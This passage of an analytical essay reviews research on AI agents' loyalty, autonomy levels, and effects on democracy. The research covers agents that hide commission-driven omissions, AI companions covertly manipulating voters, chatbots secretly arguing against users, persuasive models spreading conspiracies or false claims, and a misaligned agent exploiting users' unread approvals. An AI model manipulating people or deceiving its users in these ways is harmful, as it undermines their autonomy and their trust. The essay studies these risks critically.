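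The judges kept their ruling narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them as leaving open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. A footnote also preserves Amazon's ability to control access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments on McCarthy's article whether Amazon could now pursue the users themselves.

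Amazon has since relied on contract. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon began to block Muse, Meta's new assistant, on 20 September and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day. Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta says the agent cannot see passwords. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, but a recommender on the user's side should bypass them.

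Amazon has its own interest in which agents people use to shop. By late 2025 it was testing "Buy For Me", a feature that buys products from other companies' websites inside Amazon's app, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. In October 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that Amazon was talking with makers of outside agents about possible partnerships. A small developer of loyal agents would have little to offer Amazon in such talks.

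The appeal ruling weakens Amazon's hacking claim but gives users no right to use an agent in its online store. The rule that Kapoor and colleagues want would create that right, although they expect little new regulation of platforms in the United States. The rule would also give access to Muse, a platform agent. A right of access helps both loyal and disloyal agents, so users would need some other way to tell them apart.

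### Credentials and clearinghouses

Kapoor and colleagues propose standards that would address part of this problem. Each agent would carry a *credential* stating what it can do, which tools it has and who is accountable for it, usually without publicly naming that person or company. The credential could also certify a duty of loyalty to the user. Open protocols would let agents from different makers communicate, and *clearinghouses* would process their transactions, watch for fraud and collusion, and offer redress when something went wrong.

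Credentials would address Amazon's complaint about agents that don't identify themselves. They would also make agents easier to block, so they would help users only if a rule also protects agents' access. Large companies could try to set certification standards that small developers cannot afford to meet. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that clearinghouses would become new platforms, since each would perform one function, while a platform combines many. This is only partly reassuring, because card networks also have a narrow function and still hold great power over merchants.

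They concede that advocates could embolden criminals and would not prevent harmful interactions among many agents. Even so, they call advocates, with suitable safety rules, a Pareto improvement on platform agents, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. That claim is too strong, because platforms would lose revenue by design and victims of fraud might also be worse off. The claim that most users would gain is easier to defend.

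### Loyalty on a company's model

Many people will probably keep using agents that run on a large company's model, so the company's rules matter. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes three layers of control: OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

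A travel company that builds a booking agent on an OpenAI model could presumably limit the agent to hotels the company sells, and a traveller could not override the limit. The agent might serve the traveller well within that range but never mention a cheaper room elsewhere.

An agent can have limits and still be loyal to its user. A lawyer will not help a client commit fraud, and Lazar and Cuéllar want even an agent that shields its user to stay within the law. But legislatures, courts and professional bodies set the limits for lawyers, whereas OpenAI sets the limits for its own agents and can change them.

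OpenAI has also promised, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or for time on the site that does them no good. It said it would never deliberately compromise objectivity through hidden instructions in its own products, such as ChatGPT. These promises probably still stand, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the October version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. They matter more now that ChatGPT carries advertisements. But outsiders would struggle to check the promise about revenue, because it concerns what OpenAI intends when it trains a model, and users see only the answers.

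An agent on a hosted model cannot fully belong to the user, because the company can alter or withdraw the model. A user who runs downloaded weights avoids that dependence, but the developer's training choices still shape what the agent does. Making an agent loyal is also an unsolved technical problem, as Kapoor and colleagues admit, because an agent can misinterpret its user's instructions even when no company interferes.

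The Open Markets Institute, a US group that campaigns against monopoly, wants the law to require AI agents to be loyal to their users. Its *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* presents a report by senior fellow Sally Hubbard, who argues that AI agents doing the same kind of work as estate agents and lawyers should owe their users similar fiduciary duties. An agent that finds an airline ticket may have better information than the airline about how much its user would pay, and the user cannot easily tell whether it found the best fare or took a commission. Hubbard also recommends audits, strong protection against surveillance, and rules that stop dominant companies from shutting out rivals.

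Her examples describe what agents could do, not how often they do it. Unlike Kapoor and colleagues' plan, her remedy would also protect people who never leave a platform's agent. It would depend on the audits, since a traveller who paid too much could hardly prove it, while an auditor could compare thousands of bookings with the fares on offer at the time. Companies might also ask users to waive the duty in their terms of service, so a law would have to specify whether that is allowed.

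### How much the user is involved

Users can also keep some control by staying involved in the agent's work. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish it from *agency*, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which grows with the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy.

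Their scale has five levels, each named after the user's role. They illustrate all five with the same agent and the same request for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | How the report gets written | The user's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code. | Full control of the work |
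| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent reads the reports while the user analyses the data. | Can take over the agent's part at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks which literature to explore further. | Can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but not take over |
| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a login, an access key or approval for the report's format. | Can approve or refuse, and choose in advance which actions need approval |
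| L5 | Observer | The agent finds the sources and data, runs the analysis and writes the whole report. | Can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

A higher level of autonomy is not always better. L1 or L2 may be best for a student who wants to learn research methods. At L4, users may approve requests without reading them, and Feng and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent could exploit this.

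"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes *autonomy certificates*, digital documents that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A developer would submit the agent to an independent body with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent does not exceed a certain level. The body would run private tests before issuing the certificate, and the developer would need to renew it after changing the agent's tools or setting. Certificates could also help engineers combine agents. A team of only L1 agents, the least autonomous kind, would wait for instructions, while L5 agents, the most autonomous, might communicate too little for people to steer them easily.

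Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an *assisted evaluation*. The evaluator picks a benchmark and a pass mark, then runs the agent with no help. If it passes, it is L5. If it fails, a user helps in later rounds, first by giving approvals, then by consulting, then by collaborating more closely, until the agent passes. The kind of help it needed determines its level. The procedure can take five rounds, so an evaluator may save money by starting at the level they expect.

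In an invented example, T is 80%. The agent scores 62% alone, 71% with approvals and 84% with consultation. Only the third score is above 80%, so the agent is L3.

This rating depends heavily on capability, which Feng and colleagues say is separate from autonomy. If the developer swaps in a better model that scores 81% alone and leaves every rule about consulting the user unchanged, the agent becomes L5, although its design gives the user the same role as before. Changing the pass mark, T, also changes the rating. The original agent would be L4 with T at 70% and L5 with T at 60%.

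The test also measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, but a certificate should limit what the agent does without help. An agent that needs consultation to reach 80% might never ask for it, and might continue alone and fail. An evaluator could instead record when the agent stops to ask, and whether it goes ahead if nobody replies. Feng and colleagues already have the user log each interaction, so this would be a small change.

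A second problem is that, even if the test works well, the level shows how involved users are, not whose interests the agent serves. A shopping agent could ask for approval before every purchase, as an L4 agent should, but leave out every seller that doesn't pay it a commission. The user would still approve each purchase, but could choose only from the sellers shown. An L5 agent running on the user's own computer might serve them far better. A useful certificate would therefore record both the agent's level of autonomy and any duty of loyalty, and the issuer would have to test what the agent leaves out as well as when it asks for approval.

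## Political persuasion, deliberation and public life

An agent that picks someone's news or runs their errands could also try to change how they vote. Many people expected generative AI to sway voters in 2023 and 2024, when nearly half the world's population could take part in elections. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay found few signs that it had.

### Generative AI in the 2024 elections

Researchers who collected two million WhatsApp messages in India found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen of the 1,858 that went viral, or about 1%. The Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. Meta reported that AI-generated content made up less than 1% of the misinformation fact-checkers identified on its platforms. Campaigns used generative AI mostly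 for translation, satire and cheap publicity. People who wanted to mislead voters usually used older methods, such as putting a false caption on a real photograph.

Simon and Altay explain this with what political scientists already knew about campaigning. A review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, zero effect on which candidate Americans choose in general elections. In a later experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal effect. Most people get their political news from a few trusted sources, and those who read a lot of misinformation tend to seek it out, so producing more of it does not mean more people will see it.

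Simon and Altay say this evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtle ones. A count of viral posts would also miss anything a chatbot told one person in private, where Lazar and Cuéllar see the greater danger.

### Influence through relationships

Lazar and Cuéllar think subliminal advertising and targeted ads disappointed would-be manipulators because both only send messages one way. People give more weight to someone they trust, and more still if they want that person's approval. A manipulator can exploit this by befriending a target. That takes a lot of work and may lead nowhere, so nobody could manipulate thousands of people this way, but an AI companion could do the work at almost no cost.

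They describe three ways in which a manipulator, such as a political movement, could use a companion as its stand-in with a target, such as a voter:

- **Labour-saving proxy.** The movement starts the friendship and the companion keeps it going, while the voter believes they are talking to a person. The movement's staff step in only at decisive moments.
- **Autonomous impostor.** The companion poses as a person and carries out the whole manipulation without supervision.
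- **Takeover.** The voter knowingly befriends an AI companion. The movement later gains control of it, perhaps by buying the company that provides it, and secretly uses it to influence the voter.

Manipulation by AI companions would harm *cognitive autonomy*, a person's ability to shape their own beliefs and actions in ways they would endorse after thinking under good conditions. Lazar and Cuéllar acknowledge that nobody yet knows how well companions can manipulate people, though early evidence suggests that some users become extremely attached to them.

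Simon and Altay doubt that many people will form deep bonds with chatbots, or that such bonds would change their politics. They point to research on long-term couples. People tend to choose partners who already agree with them, and any later convergence is modest and may come from shared circumstances, such as having children or buying a house. Since even long-term partners seem to have little influence on each other's politics, they see little reason to expect more from a chatbot.

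Married couples are a limited guide to how AI companions might persuade people, because couples who agree from the start have little to persuade each other about, and few people spend years trying to convert a spouse. A companion controlled by a movement could start by agreeing with its user and gradually move away from the user's views. The research still suggests that affection alone does not pass political views from one person to another.

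Simon and Altay also think a hostile takeover is unlikely, since large companies with strong security run most of these systems. But a buyer could gain control without breaking in, and a company that owns a companion already controls it. Simon and Altay concede that they cannot rule out manipulation by the companies themselves, although they expect the public would usually notice and object.

### Open and hidden persuasion

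When Simon and Altay wrote, language models seemed no more persuasive than the best existing messages. But Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) have since found, in two survey experiments with a combined sample of 19,145, that frontier models outperformed standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*).

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. Most of the human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters among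 them also helped choose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. The table shows how much each group changed participants' opinions compared with a chat about a non-political subject.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points on a 100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
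| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only matched the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more checkable claims had more effect, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were poor at noticing false ones.

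In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. This weakens Simon and Altay's suggestion that models may persuade better when the evidence is on their side, though they had left the question open. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, so its effect on belief depends a good deal on the company that sets its instructions.

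In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from human persuaders. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

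Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in everyday chatbot use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

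The covert chatbot may have had few chances to argue, since people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often. That would fit the argument in Simon (2026), *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, that getting people's attention is now harder than changing their minds in conversation. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Campaigns would welcome that saving, but it wouldn't transform campaigning.

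The 21 points may also overstate the lasting effect of an open conversation. If the effect faded at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found, about 3 points would remain after several months. This is a rough comparison, because the two studies measured opinion differently.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI were superhumanly persuasive outside the laboratory, its effects should be visible by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. The lack of visible effects is good evidence against large effects on elections, but weaker evidence about private relationships, which outsiders can't observe.

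The eight-week study only partly tests the companion argument. It resembles a takeover, because the chatbot covertly tried to influence people who were using it for other things. But people mostly treat a general chatbot as a tool. Lazar and Cuéllar's argument depends on trust and a wish for approval, which may take longer than eight weeks to develop. The chatbot also relied on argument, while a companion could show disappointment or withdraw its affection. A small average effect could also hide a large effect on a few isolated people, which might not change an election but would be enough for a movement looking for violent recruits.

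There is even less evidence about companions that pose as people. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were talking to a stranger, without knowing whether it was human. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses a case in which University of Zurich researchers secretly ran 34 AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum between November 2024 and March 2025. The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments, tailored to each user's apparent age, gender, ethnicity and politics, and some claimed professional authority or personal trauma. The case shows that AI accounts can pose as people on a forum, but not how people respond to an AI they believe is a human friend.

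A full test would require researchers to befriend people under false pretences for months, which no ethics board should approve. This strengthens the case for Lazar and Cuéllar's proposal that companies should have to prove that their AI companions do not manipulate users. The companies already have the conversations that could settle the question, though someone independent would need to check their proof.

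### Machine-drafted common ground

The same skill with arguments might help citizens who disagree to understand one another. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, by Tessler and colleagues, begins with a trilemma described by the political scientist James Fishkin. It is hard for a democracy to involve as many people as possible, give each person's voice equal weight, and have people think issues through together, all at once. A referendum offers participation and equality but little deliberation. An online forum can offer participation and deliberation, but organised or well-resourced groups may dominate it. A citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot, offers equality and deliberation, but only to a small number of people.

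Tessler and colleagues look at whether AI can ease these trade-offs by examining the Habermas Machine, a system that several of them helped to build. It looks for common ground in a small group:

1. Each person writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts.
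4. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, and shows the group one or more of the leading drafts.
5. The group votes for a statement and criticises it. The system drafts and selects revised statements in light of the criticism, and the group votes again.

An invented example shows how step 4 can find a compromise. In a group of five, two people want to lower the voting age and two want to keep it at 18. Only one person's first choice is a trial in local elections, but the other four all rank it second, so it beats each of the other options three to two in a head-to-head comparison.

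The example also shows that a wrong prediction can change the outcome. If the model wrongly predicts that the fifth person would put a lower voting age first and the trial second, the lower voting age wins both its contests three to two. Tessler and colleagues warn that such errors may be more common for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. They suggest letting people see and correct the system's predictions.

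The team trained and tested the system with groups of up to five people in the United Kingdom, including a training sample of 2,110 people. According to the essay, participants endorsed the system's statements more than those of human mediators, and the system wrote them in seconds, while the mediators took minutes. Groups ended up less divided than they began, and participants approved of the revised statements more than the first versions. The first versions weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the revised versions gave minority opinions more weight. The main results held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a demographically representative British sample.

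Groups of five do not solve the problem of participation. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten and finding common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and finally across the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statement at each stage. It is unclear whether the statement would still contain anything specific after three rounds of compromise, and they too worry about bland statements. The system does not check whether opinions are well informed, though Tessler and colleagues propose adding an AI adviser that draws on balanced sources.

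Later work has been more practical. Researchers have used a similar tool to improve Community Notes, the corrections that X users write for misleading posts, and the early results are promising. In an earlier trial on a Stanford platform for online deliberation, participants rated discussions with an automated moderator as highly as those with a human one. Both settings are much easier than a dispute over taxes or housing, where some people will lose whatever the group decides.

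### Publics that last

In *AI and Democratic Publics*, Farrell and Han object to the view of democracy behind much of this research. They think it favours "mini-publics", small groups of randomly selected citizens who set their own interests aside, reason together and then disband. Engineers like this view because it treats politics as a problem of combining opinions efficiently, but it leaves out power, including the power to decide which questions people discuss and to ignore their answers.

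Farrell and Han think democracy lasts because the losing side expects another chance to win. That requires parties, unions, churches and movements that can bargain for their members over many years. People also form many of their political views inside such groups. Farrell and Han follow the philosopher John Dewey in using the term *public* for people who are affected by a problem, recognise it and act on it together. Feedback between members and leaders, and between individual and shared beliefs, keeps a public together.

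One of their examples is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, Islamic centres, rural organisers and about 500 childcare centres. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, the coalition's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim members, people in its Black barbershops and part of its rural base supported the ruling. Leaders who had met regularly for years negotiated a way to stay together, and in 2023 the coalition helped pass a large package of social legislation with a one-vote majority in the state senate. People who had met for a single weekend of deliberation would have had much less reason to compromise.

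The two essays draw opposite lessons from the same case, the argument among American doctors, patients and donor families over how to allocate donated kidneys. Tessler and colleagues admire the result but regret that it took 20 years, and would like AI to speed up such consultations. Farrell and Han, who say it took ten years, think repeated contact turned the opponents into a public that could accept a compromise. If they are right, an AI tool that quickly produced the same allocation formula might leave nobody willing to defend it.

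Farrell and Han would therefore ask how AI changes lasting groups and the relations between them:

- Does AI-driven microtargeting win votes without building a coalition, so that supporters have nothing to hold them together when an issue divides them?
- Do recommendation systems and chatbots make rival groups less willing to share a political system, or do they draw people towards mainstream beliefs?
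- Could the Habermas Machine help a group with strong interests of its own to find a common purpose?
- Might an openly partisan AI sometimes be more useful than one that seeks the middle ground?
- What new kinds of organisation appear when groups combine AI with older ways of organising?

Tessler and colleagues anticipate part of the objection. They note that users of the Habermas Machine never talk to each other directly, which may leave them with less trust and empathy, and that a policy they agree on can fail later without that trust. They admit that people may misstate their opinions to influence the result, and they leave open whether the system would still work in a real political dispute. They intend its statements as proposals for people to accept or reject.

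These limits answer the objection about relationships better than the one about power. Tessler and colleagues leave open who should train and run the system and say little about what would make a government act on the result. Farrell and Han's alternative also has weaknesses. They acknowledge that few American political groups work as ISAIAH does and that civic associations helped the Nazis rise in Weimar Germany, so a lasting public is not always good for democracy. The two positions are compatible if an existing coalition uses the Habermas Machine to prepare for its own negotiations. Researchers could then check whether the coalition survives its next dispute, which would be a better test than approval after a 15-minute exercise.

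### What citizens should not delegate

Lazar and Cuéllar want agents to protect citizens and speak for them, but they think some democratic work should stay with people. They take three tasks from the political theorist Mark Warren: including everyone entitled to take part, forming a shared agenda and will, and making collective decisions.

Lazar and Cuéllar think some of the reasons for taking part in public deliberation, and for including others in it, can't be satisfied if agents stand in for people. If a town council used an agent to represent immigrants who rarely come to its meetings, it might learn what they want, but the immigrants would still not have taken part, and their neighbours would not have had to deal with them as equals. An agent could instead help the immigrants attend by translating the discussion or explaining the procedure.

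Agenda-setting matters partly because citizens who have to argue with others may come to see a question from the public's point of view and not only their own. An agent that calculated the best compromise between their existing preferences would leave out that change in perspective. Lazar and Cuéllar still allow agents to point out neglected issues, reduce hostility and identify common ground, which covers most of what the Habermas Machine does.

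Lazar and Cuéllar set the strictest limits on AI's role in making democratic decisions. When interests conflict, someone has to lose, and the losers have reason to accept the result only if they can see how it was reached and challenge it. The procedure therefore has to be simple and transparent, like counting votes. Deep learning systems are too complex for this, and publishing a model's weights would not make its reasoning clearer to ordinary citizens. Lazar and Cuéllar reject "computational democracy" for this reason. They think its supporters treat democracy only as a way to calculate what the electorate wants, when it is also a way to settle competing claims fairly.

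Citizens can question legislators, hear their reasons and vote them out, but they have no comparable check on a model. The objection therefore can't rest on opacity alone, since legislators' thinking is hidden too. A system could avoid this lack of accountability by leaving the final vote to people, as the Habermas Machine does, but it would still choose which drafts they vote on. In a group of 1,000, few people would see the drafts it discarded. To keep control of its agenda, a group would need to be able to inspect those drafts and add its own.
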